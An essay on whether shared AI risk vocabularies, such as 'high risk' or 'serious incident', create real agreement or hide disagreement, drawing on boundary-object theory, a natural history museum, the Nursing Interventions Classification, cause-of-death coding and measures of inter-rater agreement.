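# Do shared AI risk vocabularies align organisations or hide disagreement?

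## What a shared AI risk vocabulary is supposed to do

A risk vocabulary is a set of named risk categories, such as "bias", "high risk" or "serious incident", that an organisation or regulator wants several groups to use, with or without written definitions. A taxonomy is a risk vocabulary arranged in classes and subclasses. Companies that build or use AI keep risk vocabularies so that people with different jobs can report the same failures, compare them and act on them.

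Suppose a bank plans to use an AI system to score loan applications. An engineer, an executive and a compliance officer all sign a form that rates the system "high risk". The engineer means that the system failed a test. The executive means that it could cost the bank money or bring bad press. The compliance officer means that credit scoring falls into a legal category that carries extra duties, however well this system performs. All three sign honestly, but the bank may still have no shared view of the danger.

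Each of these meanings is used in practice. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) shows how an auditing firm turns a risk label into a rating. It applies the label "leakage of personal data" to published test results for an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4, which record how often the model revealed an email address that someone had placed in its context. The rate was 0% when the prompt contained no examples of a model giving an address away, 51% with one example and 84% with three. On the firm's scale, 84% falls in the top band of severity, and the worst result sets the grade, so the model got an E. Where each band starts is a judgement. The top band starts at 60% for personal data in the context but at 30% for personal data memorised in training, because the user doesn't know that the memorised data are there.

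The executive's meaning is closer to what US securities law calls a material risk, one that a reasonable investor would likely consider important. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents with filings that the companies involved had made before and after. Companies disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as damage to the supply of news. Alphabet's filings covered the type of risk behind its Gemini chatbot telling a student to die, but not the type behind changes to Google's search algorithms that cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. These figures describe what companies write for investors under threat of liability, and executives may privately worry about more.

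Compliance officers take their risk labels from legislation. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) describes risk levels set by EU lawmakers, who treat the systems on one list as high risk by default. Engineers may not see the same danger in those systems. In *ExploreGen*, Herdel, Šćepanović and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 sort uses of facial recognition into the Act's classes, and more than half came out as high-risk or prohibited. Compliance experts judged 94.5% of the classifications correct, but developers who had not seen the classes rated most of the uses as only slightly risky for society. The study had 25 participants and covered one technology, so the size of the gap means little, but a gap is unsurprising when one group applies a statute and the other judges danger.

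### What its advocates expect

The case for a common vocabulary starts from the lack of one. For *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) consulted 42 people who work on AI risk in banks, consultancies, government, universities and elsewhere, and found no common way of describing types of incident. In financial services, compliance teams were relying on news links that colleagues passed around.

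The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wants its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations, to provide "common language and understanding". According to *Appendix D* of the framework, the language should be clear enough for senior executives to follow and still technical enough for practitioners to use.

Advocates expect three practical gains from a shared vocabulary, including faster reporting. Under the EU AI Act, a company has two, ten or fifteen days to report a serious incident, depending on the harm, so its staff have to classify the harm before they know the deadline. They should be able to do this faster if they have already agreed on the categories.

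A shared vocabulary is also supposed to make incident records comparable. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, written for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) set out 29 reporting criteria, seven of them mandatory, so that governments and companies can learn from harms in other countries. They argue that countries should agree on the format before building their reporting schemes, since aligning them afterwards would cost more. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, also argue that analysts struggle to compare incidents because databases and laws define them differently.

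The third gain is clear responsibility. *The Unified Control Framework* (Eisenberg, Gamboa and Sherman, 2025) was written for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software. It links 15 types of risk and about 50 scenarios to 42 controls, which are actions such as restricting access to a system. The types often match departments, so naming a risk helps identify who should handle it. One control can also help an organisation comply with several laws.

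All of this is plausible, but almost none of it is evidence about behaviour. Eisenberg and colleagues checked their framework by mapping it onto Colorado's AI law, which can show that the categories cover the text of the law but not that an engineer and a lawyer would put the same failure in the same category.

### Four outcomes

Groups that adopt the same label may also develop *shared meaning*, applying the label to the same events, at the same threshold and with the same consequence. A threshold is the level of severity, likelihood or capability at which a label begins to apply. With shared meaning, all three signatories at the bank would use "high risk" to mean that the system had wrongly rejected more than an agreed share of applicants, and all three would expect the launch to stop.

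They could also reach *working coordination*, in which they understand the label differently but still act on it in ways that meet each other's needs. The engineer reruns the failed test, the compliance officer puts the result in the legal file, and the executive delays the launch until both have finished. Sociologists call a category that supports this kind of cooperation a boundary object.

In *hidden disagreement*, the groups use the label for different events, thresholds or consequences without noticing or saying so. The executive takes "high risk" to mean that the company should buy insurance, and launches on Monday, while the engineer believes that the form blocks the launch. Open disagreement would be safer because someone could resolve it.

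The remaining possibility is *shared error*, in which everyone agrees on what the label means and where it applies but is wrong about the danger. For example, the bank's three signatories might all trust a test that excludes the applicants the system treats worst.

To tell whether a shared vocabulary reflects agreement or hides disagreement, one can ask whether the groups using it pick the same events, use the same threshold, attach the same consequence, and would notice a mismatch. If the first three answers are yes, that rules out hidden disagreement, but the groups could still share the same mistake. Only evidence about the danger itself, such as later injuries or an independent test, can show whether they do. A no is not necessarily a problem. Sidhu and colleagues note that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently, and that having several taxonomies can be useful when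 one sorts incidents by cause and another by harm. They are more concerned about conflicting definitions in law, because a legal definition determines what a company has to do.

### Words, meanings and interests

People who agree on a label can still fail to agree on anything else. *The Dynamics of Firm Knowledge and Competitive Advantage* (Carlile, 2004) offers one explanation from research on product development. It distinguishes three problems that arise where groups of specialists meet.

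At what he calls a syntactic boundary, the groups lack common words. Once they have a term such as "price" or a technical specification, they can pass information across as long as conditions stay stable. At a semantic boundary, they have the words but lack a common meaning, usually because something new has come up. They then have to learn enough about each other's work to translate, for example by working out what "price" now means. At a pragmatic boundary, their interests conflict. Somebody has to give something up, so the groups must negotiate and change how they work.

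Atherton, Schwartz and Fontana compiled a glossary for NIST to give people a common language and make discussions of AI more effective. A glossary helps when people use a word such as "model" in different senses, but a written definition does not guarantee that everyone will read it the same way. In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) had 78 employees of one large company classify AI systems under the EU AI Act. A system's class can depend on whether it is a "safety component", a term that the Act defines. EU machinery law defines the same term differently, and the researchers warn that someone who knows the machinery definition could misclassify a system without noticing. Participants made most use of definitions and worked examples, so definitions helped, but participants needed the examples as well.

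Conflicting interests are harder still. If an executive's bonus depends on a spring launch, a delay will cost them money however well "high risk" is defined. Carlile illustrates this with jet engines. When General Electric began to sell engines at cost and earn its money from servicing them, it had to let maintenance workers challenge its designers and press for design changes. Its rival Pratt & Whitney bought service companies but left its engines and organisation much as they were, and in most cases lost money when it serviced its own engines. The example fits the theory but does not test it. Still, organisations using a risk form could easily make the mistake Carlile describes, treating a conflict of interests as a matter of passing on information.

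Real cases will not fit neatly under his three headings. In *The dynamics of (dis)integrated risk management*, Arena, Arnaboldi and Palermo use the headings to study how companies manage risk, and caution that the three problems are likely to overlap in that setting. For example, a dispute over what "high risk" means may well also be a dispute over who pays.

### Counting agreement

Disagreement can stay hidden in a monthly report. In a hypothetical example, two teams at one company review the same 100 incidents, and each marks 20 of them "high risk". The totals match even if the teams chose different incidents.

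| | Team B: high risk | Team B: not high risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Team A: high risk** | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| **Team A: not high risk** | 12 | 68 | 80 |
| **Total** | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Management sees 20 incidents from each team, so the totals match. Raw agreement is 76%, because the teams marked the same 8 incidents and left the same 68 unmarked. But two teams that each picked 20 incidents at random would be expected to agree on 68% (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68), because both would leave most incidents unmarked.

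Cohen's kappa is a standard statistic that corrects for this. It takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most that the teams could have achieved beyond chance:

(0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.08 / 0.32 = 0.25

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. The overlap was also low, as both teams marked only a quarter of the 32 incidents that either team marked.

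Each team has 12 incidents that the other left out, so they must be ranking the incidents by different criteria. If they ranked them alike and differed only in how strict their thresholds were, the longer list would contain all of the shorter one.

Correcting for chance agreement also matters with real data. In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), two annotators labelled the AI risks in companies' annual reports. They agreed 95.5% of the time on reputational risks and 90% on legal ones, yet kappa, which corrects for chance, was lower for reputational risks (0.75) than for legal ones (0.80). Based on these figures, the agreement expected by chance was about 82% for reputational risks and 50% for legal ones.

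Agreement also depends on how much judgement a category requires. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), four raters classified 87 requirements of the EU AI Act, and agreement between pairs of raters ranged from 0.46 to 0.83. They agreed most about duties to produce documents and least about which requirements pointed to a risk specific to AI. Detailed instructions can improve agreement considerably. When Allmendinger and colleagues gave two language models the same written codebook, the models reached a kappa of 0.88 to 0.90 on the type of harm, though neither model had a department's interests to protect.

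Kappa doesn't measure consequences. Two teams could mark the same 20 incidents, score a perfect 1, and then respond quite differently. They could also both be wrong about all 20. A kappa of 0.25 might be harmless if one team looks for privacy breaches, the other looks for security holes, and somebody deals with all 32 marked incidents.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Eight cases, with different kinds of evidence, bear on which outcome a common vocabulary produces. Three of the older cases are studies of people using common categories at work in a natural history museum, in nursing, where a standard classification lists what nurses do, and in two large Italian companies. Such a study can reveal working coordination because it follows a label from one group to the next and shows what each group did with it, but it covers few places. Arena and colleagues, who collected their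 material on the Italian companies between 2004 and 2011, say that two cases do not support comprehensive generalisations. The older cases can show that an outcome is possible and how it came about, but not how often it happens in organisations that build or use AI.

The other older case is an accident investigation into how NASA classified the foam that struck its space shuttles. Investigators can demand memos and testimony, and they know what the danger turned out to be, so they can catch a shared error that nobody saw at the time. But because they start from a disaster, they pay much less attention to the times when the same labels did no harm, and hindsight makes warnings look clearer than they were.

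The evidence on AI product teams and the word "fairness" comes mainly from interviews. Interviews can show what people mean by a word, in their own terms, but people do not always do what they say they do, and the researcher's presence can change their answers. Schnitzer and colleagues ran into the second problem when they sat in on 11 of their 78 participants. Only a quarter of those who later answered a questionnaire reported trouble with the wording of the questions, perhaps because the researchers had been there to explain it.

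The three remaining cases compare documents: public lists of AI risks, laws and standards, and the danger thresholds that frontier AI developers publish. A reader can check exactly where two texts would classify the same event differently or attach different duties to it. These comparisons don't show whether anyone follows the texts. An organisation's formal procedures often differ from what its people do, which researchers call decoupling.

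## A natural history museum: working together without agreeing

The best-known study of people who work together without agreeing is *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (Star and Griesemer, 1989). Susan Leigh Star, a sociologist, and James Griesemer, a philosopher of biology, used letters, field notebooks and other papers to reconstruct the early years of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at Berkeley, from 1907 to 1939. They wanted to explain how people who collected for quite different reasons built a collection good enough for research, and they concluded that "consensus is not necessary for cooperation".

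### Five views of one animal

Annie Alexander, heir to a Hawaiian shipping and sugar fortune, founded the museum in 1908 and paid for its building, staff and expeditions. She was also an amateur collector who contributed more than 20,000 specimens. She saw California's wildlife disappearing as settlement spread, and she was much more interested in making a careful record of it than in evolutionary theory.

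Joseph Grinnell, the museum's first director, was mainly interested in theory. Darwin had said little about which forces in the environment drive natural selection, and Grinnell hoped to fill the gap with a theory of how environments themselves change. A single animal was of little use to him because he needed to know which species lived together in one place, at what season, and how that changed over decades. He also wanted to make Berkeley a centre of authority on the west coast, which meant having his own staff write up the material even if federal scientists could do it faster.

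Amateur collectors enjoyed the camping trips, wanted to take part in real science and hoped it would lend weight to their conservation work. Trappers mostly wanted money. In 1911 Alexander complained that the ordinary trapper "can't see anything in a skin except its commercial value". She also found it nearly impossible to stop trappers from killing animals with a blow to the head, which broke the skulls. University administrators judged the museum by the funding and prestige it brought in. When this annoyed Alexander, Grinnell advised her not to resent it, since "they don't know any better".

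The disagreement had limits, though. Most of these groups wanted to preserve California's nature, and the museum paid those who didn't care. All of them also came to accept that specimens should arrive intact and well labelled, even though the groups had different uses for them.

### Strict rules for recording

Star and Griesemer credit the museum's success to standardised methods and what they call boundary objects. Later writers give the methods less attention, but the boundary objects depend on them.

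Grinnell's instructions to collectors were fussy. One handout told them to number everything from an expedition in a single series, whether it was a skin, a nest or a road-kill, and to give the altitude and county of each capture. They had to report the facts in a fixed order, punctuate carefully, and put the contents of an animal's cheek pouches in a small labelled envelope or box. They also had to write full notes, even when the details seemed worthless, because nobody could anticipate what later researchers would need.

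Grinnell needed this detail to study what limited where animals lived. From the labels and notes, the museum's scientists listed the species present at each location. They mapped these and identified ecological zones by looking for groups of species whose ranges had the same limits. Separately, they mapped conditions such as temperature, rainfall and humidity, then laid one set of maps over the other. The conditions whose boundaries best matched those of the animals' ranges were the most likely to be limiting them. A collector who wrote down the wrong county would put an animal in the wrong zone, and nobody looking at the skin years later could detect the mistake.

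An amateur could follow the instructions without knowing any of this, since they covered how to collect an animal but not why anyone should want it. They also had to be simple enough to follow while camping in the wilderness and trying to catch small mammals. Collectors could disagree with Grinnell about why a specimen mattered *because* the rules for recording it were strict. If each collector had written down only what seemed important to them, the many skins they collected would have given Grinnell very little evidence.

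Star and Griesemer do not say how many records were unusable, but the system worked well enough to last. Other American museums adopted it, Berkeley was still teaching it in the 1980s, and scientists still consulted Grinnell's monographs.

### Four kinds of boundary object

A boundary object is a thing or category flexible enough for each group to use in its own way and stable enough for all of them to recognise. Its structure is loose when the groups share it and tighter when a single group uses it for its own work. Star and Griesemer found four types at the museum but did not think the list was complete.

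A *repository* is an ordered, indexed collection, such as a library or the museum's specimens. People can take out what they need without first negotiating over their purposes. The same index lets one visitor find a single skin and another find every mouse from one valley.

An *ideal type* is a simplified description that fits no actual case exactly. A species is one example. No individual bird is "the song sparrow", but an amateur and a theorist can both use the term, and each can add the detail their work requires.

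With *coincident boundaries*, groups share an outline but fill it in differently. Amateurs and conservationists drew maps of California that showed campsites, trails and good places to collect. The biologists' maps had the same state borders but showed shaded "life zones", an ecological concept. Each group could do its own work and still know that they were all talking about the same place.

The last type is the *standardised form*. Collectors filled one in whenever they obtained an animal, so that a researcher who had never met them could read the same facts in the same format.

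Lee (2007), in *Boundary Negotiating Artifacts*, points out that repositories and forms are standardised by definition, and that maps arguably are too. If so, boundary objects and strict methods are hardly separate explanations. Lee also notes that the 1989 paper's title mentions boundary objects but not the methods, an omission many later researchers repeated.

### A loose label is not enough

The concept became popular. By April 2016, Google Scholar listed more than 6,300 citations of the original article (Huvila, Anderson and colleagues, *Boundary Objects in Information Science*, 2016), and researchers had applied the term to gender, medicine and water. In *Regreso sobre la noción de objeto frontera*, Trompette and Vinck complain that many of these researchers adopted its idea of flexible meanings but overlooked the standards and conventions underneath.

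Star made the same complaint herself. *Ceci n'est pas un objet-frontière !* (Star, 2010), whose English title is "This is Not a Boundary Object", lists three components of the original idea. The first is flexible interpretation. The second is that the object's structure comes from what the groups need to know and do to work together. The third is movement back and forth between the loose version everyone shares and the precise versions each group uses.

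Reading Sociology (2011) notes in a summary of the article that almost anything would be a boundary object if flexible interpretation were enough. Star's own example was the American flag, as Stoytcheva recounts in *The American flag in context*. People interpret the flag differently, but calling it a boundary object for that reason tells us little. It would be more useful to study the people whose work intersects through it.

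The same test applies to the bank's form marked "high risk". The three signatories read the words differently, so the form meets Star's condition of flexibility. To meet her other conditions, the engineer, the executive and the compliance officer must need something from one another, and each must be able to trace the shared words to the detail behind them. If the compliance officer can look up which test the system failed and put the result in the legal file, the form may well be a boundary object. If it holds only a rating and three signatures, it is closer to the flag.

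A company cannot create a boundary object just by announcing one. Huvila and colleagues describe a distinction between objects that managers promote as bridges between groups and objects that the groups come to use that way. Even a familiar object can fail. Lee recounts Bechky's study of a semiconductor equipment manufacturer, where engineers found their own drawings clear but the assemblers found them too abstract. The two groups had to talk the drawings through or find something tangible to point to. They noticed the problem presumably because it is hard to assemble a machine from a drawing you can't read. It is much easier to sign a risk form without understanding what the other signatories mean by it, so a similar misunderstanding there could go unnoticed.

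Star also thought boundary objects tend to change under official pressure. In a passage Moore quotes, she observed that administrators and regulators often try to control the movement between loose and precise versions of an object and to make the two equivalent. That could be an improvement if the groups need one meaning, but it could also remove the freedom that let them cooperate.

### The case for leaving meanings open

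The museum illustrates a broader argument that people often cooperate better when they leave some things undefined. In 1984, the communication scholar Eric Eisenberg argued that "strategic ambiguity" can serve people in organisations better than the clarity most of his colleagues encouraged, because people have several goals that often conflict. Ambiguity allows what he called unified diversity. For example, a hospital's doctors and accountants can both support "quality care" while having different priorities. It also makes change easier, since leaders can reinterpret an old phrase instead of replacing it. Eisenberg also thought that ambiguity preserves privileged positions, which mainly benefits the people who hold them.

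In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1995) offers the related idea that people in legal disputes can agree on a result, and on fairly narrow reasons for it, without agreeing on any fundamental principle. *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, also by Sunstein, suggests that the same thing happens in many areas of life outside law. In Sunstein's account, people who disagree about an abstraction move to something more specific, so the idea gives less support to vague labels than it may seem to.

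Suppose the bank's three signatories agree to delay the launch until the system wrongly rejects fewer than 2% of good applicants. The engineer wants a better model, the compliance officer wants to meet a legal duty and the executive wants to avoid a scandal. This is an incompletely theorised agreement in the 1995 sense, because the three agree on a definite action and differ only in their reasons. Agreeing that the system is "high risk" without agreeing on what happens next is almost the reverse.

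Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, argues that agreement on abstract phrases such as "freedom of speech" is crucial when people with deep disagreements have to write a constitution. But a constitution usually comes with courts, which work out what the phrase means in particular cases. A company that adopts a deliberately vague risk category also needs somebody to decide what it means in particular cases.

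### When vagueness works

The argument for open meanings assumes that the groups would struggle to cooperate if they had to settle their differences. That was probably true at the museum, where a fur trapper was unlikely to become an evolutionary biologist. It is less obviously true in an office. An engineer and a compliance officer who use "high risk" differently might settle the difference in half an hour if either raised it, in which case the vagueness gains them nothing.

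The argument also depends on people being free to act on their own interpretation. In a 1996 study summarised in the Institute for PR's *Ambiguous Communication*, Markham examined how staff at a small design company experienced ambiguous messages from management. The study was motivated by the concern that ambiguity may not encourage many viewpoints if employees can't speak freely to their managers. In such a company, the boss may end up deciding what an undefined word means.

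Most importantly, what each group does has to remain useful to the others. *The Burden of Ambiguity* (2018), a study of a cooperative, provides some evidence. Vague bylaws let the cooperative's members reinterpret its goals and make the changes it needed to become solvent, but vague job descriptions left key positions dysfunctional and led to a crisis. This is only one case, but it fits the museum, where purposes were left open but tasks were clearly defined. Huvila and colleagues cite a more serious failure among agencies that deal with intimate partner violence. The agencies' different priorities created gaps between their services, policies and the law that could directly harm survivors.

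### Compatible records and single decisions

Groups can manage with compatible outputs when each can finish its own part separately and no group's use of a shared object spoils it for the others. Star and Griesemer mention an expedition to Mongolia on which palaeontologists wanted fossils that local people used in geomancy and dissolved in liquid to drink. Both groups valued the fossils highly, but drinking them left nothing for a museum to collect. The trappers caused a milder version of the problem, because a blow to an animal's head left a skin to sell but ruined the skull.

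Groups need a joint judgement when they can take only one action. The bank's system will either go live on Monday or it won't, and three private interpretations of "high risk" can't all determine which. The museum also had to decide where to send expeditions, whom to hire and how to spend its money. Letting people understand a specimen differently helped them cooperate without consensus, but it didn't settle these questions. Alexander, who had the money and authority, settled them. She hired and fired staff and approved expenses in minute detail, and Grinnell asked for her approval before sending anyone into the field.

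A risk rating also differs from the museum's field notes, which recorded where and when someone caught an animal and left readers to draw their own conclusions. The rating is already a conclusion, and a reader can't work back from it to the observations. The closest equivalent to Grinnell's notebooks in an AI company would be a strict incident record, with the system's version, the input, the output and the people affected. An engineer, a lawyer and an executive could each reach a different rating from that record without misleading the others. They would still need an agreed threshold, or someone with Alexander's authority, to decide whether to switch the system off.

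### Who wrote the rules

Grinnell set the rules that made the museum's cooperation possible. His theory determined what collectors had to write down, and Star and Griesemer say collectors had to meet his standards to get money or scientific recognition. Isto Huvila sees this kind of influence in all boundary objects. In a 2011 study of archaeological reports, quoted in Stoytcheva's *The Boundaries of Boundary Objects (cont'd.)*, he argues that making or reshaping a boundary object is "always an attempt to make a hegemonic intervention". He means that one group is trying to get others to accept its view as the normal one.

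The objection fits the museum rather well, though "always" is a strong word. Star and Griesemer were aware of the problem. They thank an anonymous referee for pointing out the limits of a model based on cooperation, and they list coercion and silencing as other ways of dealing with conflicting views. They reply that protocols which merely impose one group's vision are sure to fail.

That reply is most convincing when people can leave. An amateur could keep specimens at home and a trapper could sell to someone else, so Grinnell had to keep his demands tolerable. In their later work on classifications, Bowker and Star reserved the term "boundary object" for groups of roughly equal standing and excluded the weights and measures that colonial governments imposed. Employees are less free than Grinnell's amateurs to refuse a company risk form they find useless. They may fill it in anyway, so an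 imposed vocabulary can survive for years without a shared meaning.

It is hard to know what the museum's less powerful participants thought of the arrangement. Star and Griesemer admit to a "managerial bias", because the university kept the administrators' papers in a central archive while records of the many amateur collectors were scattered. The account of the careless trapper, for example, comes from a letter by the woman who was buying his skins. Collectors who found the rules too fussy and gave up would have left few papers in a university archive. Lee suggests this bias may have helped create the impression that boundary objects pass smoothly between groups and satisfy everyone.

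## The Nursing Interventions Classification: common labels, local practice

Unlike the museum's collectors, who recorded animals, nurses who adopt a common classification record their own work, and other people can use that record to pay, judge or replace them. This shaped the Nursing Interventions Classification (NIC), a standard list of the treatments nurses perform. A team of nursing researchers in Iowa, led by Joanne McCloskey and Gloria Bulechek, began building it in the late 1980s.

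For *Sorting Things Out*, Bowker and Star (1999) studied the team while it was still adding to the list. Star is the sociologist from the museum study, and Geoffrey Bowker is a historian of science. They read the minutes of the team's meetings, sat in on some of them and held 18 long interviews with its researchers. Their evidence about what the designers intended is therefore much stronger than their evidence about what nurses in different hospitals went on to do.

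### Why nurses wanted a list

Nursing used to leave little trace in hospital records. Some hospitals removed nurses' notes from patients' files after discharge, stored them somewhere less accessible, and destroyed them once the statute of limitations expired, according to a 1990 textbook on medical records quoted in *Classifying Nursing Work*, by Bowker, Star and Spasser. One nurse protested "I am not a bed!" because accountants often included the cost of nursing in the price of the room.

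Nursing departments sometimes lost money when nurses stood in for physical therapists at weekends, because the payment went to the physical therapy department or to the hospital at large. A nursing department that could name what its staff had done would be better placed to ask for the money.

The team also wanted to use NIC for research, alongside a list of nursing diagnoses and a list of outcomes. Researchers could then look at patients with the same diagnosis across many hospitals, see which treatments nurses had given them, and check whether those treatments helped. This required nurses to use words consistently, and one team member asked how "therapeutic play" differed from "play therapy". A later article, *Standardized Nursing Language*, lists better communication, improved patient care and easier assessment of nurses' competence among the benefits of a common vocabulary. People now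 have much the same hopes for AI risk categories.

To build the list, the team separated interventions from their component activities and recruited a large network of nursing researchers to narrow down a preliminary version. They tested the result with surveys and focus groups. Nurses at field sites tried out the categories and proposed new ones at regional and specialist meetings. According to *Nursing interventions classification (NIC)* (1995), the first published version came out in May 1992 with 336 interventions. The team added more than 50 over the next few years and arranged the interventions in a taxonomy of six domains and 26 classes.

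Each entry has a label, a definition, a list of activities and a few background readings. Some entries are precise, such as "Epidural Analgesia Administration", which means preparing narcotic painkillers and delivering them into the epidural space, near the spinal cord. Others are looser. "Humor" is defined as building relationships by helping patients to notice, enjoy and share things that are "funny, amusing, or ludicrous". Its 15 activities include finding out what kind of humour the patient likes and whether the patient tends to laugh or smile, choosing material that produces "moderate arousal", such as picturing a forbidding authority figure in underwear, and encouraging silliness.

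This entry had a serious purpose, although it is easy to mock. Nurses cheer up frightened patients, and most would call it part of the job, but hospital accounts had no way to record it.

### Three demands that conflict

Bowker and Star argue that no classification of work can fully meet three demands at once. *Comparability* means a label describes the same work at every site. *Visibility* means work missing from the old records appears in the new ones. *Control* means the people doing the work keep some discretion over how they do it.

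Records would be easiest to compare if they spelled out every step in the same way for every hospital, but that would leave nurses little to decide. Looser records would protect nurses' judgement but leave out some of their work. Omissions do more harm once a list exists, because readers who believe it is complete will assume that the missing work doesn't happen.

The Iowa team wanted every hospital to adopt the whole vocabulary for the sake of comparability, even though a geriatric hospital has no use for "Newborn Care". In the team's validation studies, nurses in several specialties expected to use between 20% and 80% of the terms routinely. A hospital would have found it more convenient to cut and rewrite the list to suit itself, but if every hospital had done so, they would no longer have had a common language.

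To make nursing visible, the team had to decide what counted as nursing. It started with bedside care because, as one member said, "Nurses think that laying hands on patients is nursing." But nurses also have to check the resuscitation cart on every shift, and a hospital that paid by the list would not pay for that time unless the list had an entry for it. The second edition added such indirect care but still left out administrative work, such as supervising other nurses.

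The team also wanted the classification to look respectable. Research supported leech therapy, but the team left it out of the first edition because critics might seize on its medieval associations. They added it to the second edition once they felt more secure. They rejected another intervention because it lacked research evidence, and the researcher who had proposed it planned to publish a paper on it herself and then resubmit it, citing the paper. Her paper may have been good research, but a treatment could be missing from the list simply because nobody had written it up yet.

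Control caused trouble with the nurses. Veterans disliked being reminded to shake down a thermometer after taking a temperature, and they called such entries "NSS", for "no shit, Sherlock". Humour had the opposite problem of being hard to define, and nobody could say whether sarcasm counted or how much an insurer should pay for humour. The greater fear was that administrators who could see nursing as a series of small tasks would give the simple ones to lower-paid staff. McCloskey accepted this risk and told the researchers that nurses should deal with such questions openly instead of leaving their work tacit.

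### Fixed labels and loose activities

The team's rule of thumb was that hospitals had to use the copyrighted labels and definitions unchanged but could make modest changes to the activities. Enforcement was ultimately up to the publisher. Even the standard list could include contradictory activities under one intervention, so two hospitals could report the same treatment and do different things.

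Suppose two hospitals each record "Humor" for 200 patients. Nurses at one find out what each patient thinks is funny and choose material to match, while nurses at the other are silly with everybody. Suppose also that the tailored version gets patients home a day earlier and the other has no effect. A researcher who pooled the records would find an average benefit of half a day, which is wrong for both hospitals, and could not tell why from the labels. But a nursing director who only wanted to show that staff spend time on patients' morale could reasonably use both counts.

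The team did this deliberately, for reasons that Bowker and Star report. Local practice differed, and nurses valued the freedom to follow their own judgement. Vague activities also made it harder for accountants to split up the job. Finally, nurses had to be willing to fill in the form. McCloskey had said in 1981 that few nursing care plans were ever written, although hospital accreditation and Medicare both required them. This is a clear case of decoupling, and a longer, more patronising form would probably have made it worse.

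The nurses who designed NIC knew that practice varied and had a rule about how much it could, so they were not hiding a disagreement from themselves. But if an administrator's or insurer's accountants can't see how the work divides up, they also can't see when two hospitals mean different things by a label, and they may well treat the totals as equivalent. The same vocabulary could therefore let nurses coordinate while misleading people who read only the totals. Bowker and Star do not document anyone being misled this way, but interviews with designers were unlikely to uncover it.

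Some test sites objected to the flexible lists of activities. They wanted software in which a diagnosis would call up an intervention with one well-defined set of activities, and a flexible list is nearly useless for that. The designers seem to have regarded some of the detail as temporary, since they thought the classification had to be wordy for now but could become briefer as nursing practice became more standard.

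The fixed parts of NIC were also controversial because somebody had to choose them. In an open letter published in 1995, the nursing scholar William Cody accused the team of excluding the theorists who had given nursing its academic standing, and asked how it could standardise the profession's language by adopting "the language of only one paradigm". The team replied that nursing had moved beyond those theorists' grand models. Bowker and colleagues also report a more practical complaint from nurses at one test site, who compared learning NIC and its computer system to going to a new foreign country every day and felt they had gone from experts to novices.

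### Causes of death

Totals can also mislead when a classification specifies the details. Countries use the International Classification of Diseases (ICD) to report causes of death. It comes with a standard death certificate and detailed coding rules, and international bodies have revised it roughly every ten years since the 1890s. Its figures can still change when the pattern of disease stays the same.

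One cause is what doctors are willing to write. In 1927 the Netherlands made the statistical cause of death confidential, so doctors no longer had to worry about what the family might read. Recorded deaths from syphilis, diabetes and suicide then rose considerably in Amsterdam, while those from benign tumours and from secondary conditions such as sepsis fell. The most likely explanation is that doctors had been recording many of the syphilis, diabetes and suicide deaths under more acceptable causes.

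The way terms are coded also affects the recorded data. In *The effect of physician terminology preference on coronary heart disease mortality*, Sorlie and Gold (1987) coded 2,268 Maryland deaths from heart disease under both the eighth and ninth revisions of the ICD. Doctors there preferred general cardiovascular terms to terms specific to the heart, and the two revisions put these general terms in different classes. Maryland's recorded death rate from chronic ischaemic heart disease therefore changed between 1978 and 1979 partly because of the new codebook. Anyone who saw only the published rates could have mistaken this for a change in people's health.

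Doctors also disagree about the cause of death itself. Bowker and Star cite Mick Bloor's 1991 work on death certification, in which clinicians and pathologists agreed on the underlying cause only 61% of the time. Checks on coders may not reveal such problems either. In a 1966 article, the sociologist Julius Roth described working on a survey whose coders thought the categories were inadequate. The project tested their agreement every two months, and on those days they conspired to produce a reliability score of 0.70 so that the research could go on. Survey coding differs from death certification, but Roth's account is a good reason to ask how an organisation obtained its agreement statistics.

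Some deaths fit none of the listed causes. A *residual category* is whatever a classification leaves over, whether it is marked "other" or left outside the scheme. A busy doctor can choose "other" to get back to patients sooner. The ICD's designers expected this and put "not elsewhere classified" in many places in the list, but never at the top level. This spreads out the uncertain cases so that no single disease or region absorbs most of them. It protects the overall statistics fairly well but doesn't explain the individual deaths.

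Bowker and Star nonetheless say that giving up on the ICD would throw away a great deal of information. They recommend studying the local habits as data in their own right. *Chopping reference to cook cause of death data*, Sundberg's interview study of doctors and official coders in Sweden, describes both groups still coping with the clash between medical practice and statistical categories.

### Where to fix a meaning

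Grinnell's museum dictated how collectors recorded an animal but let them keep their own purposes. The Iowa team did almost the opposite, fixing the name and purpose of each treatment and letting hospitals vary the procedure. Grinnell's choice produced better data for questions that nobody had thought of yet. But nurses, who were recording their own work, had more to lose from a detailed record than collectors describing dead animals, and a scheme that required one might have collected very little that was true.

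A sensible rule is to standardise whatever people will compare and leave other decisions to the person doing the work. An AI company could apply this to a label such as "bias review" by defining what a review has to establish and letting each team choose tests that suit its product. Managers could then count the completed reviews, but they could not use the count to decide which product was fairer. For that they would need a common test, or at least a record of which test each team had run. Keeping that record would take little effort, and it would let readers see differences in practice without forcing every team to work the same way.

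This arrangement is much less suitable for a category that must trigger an urgent decision. A nurse records "Humor" after deciding to cheer a patient up, so the decision doesn't depend on the label. But classifying an event as a "serious incident" can start a legal deadline. If two teams set different thresholds for that label, one may report a failure that the other never reports, and letting each team choose its own detailed activities won't fix that.

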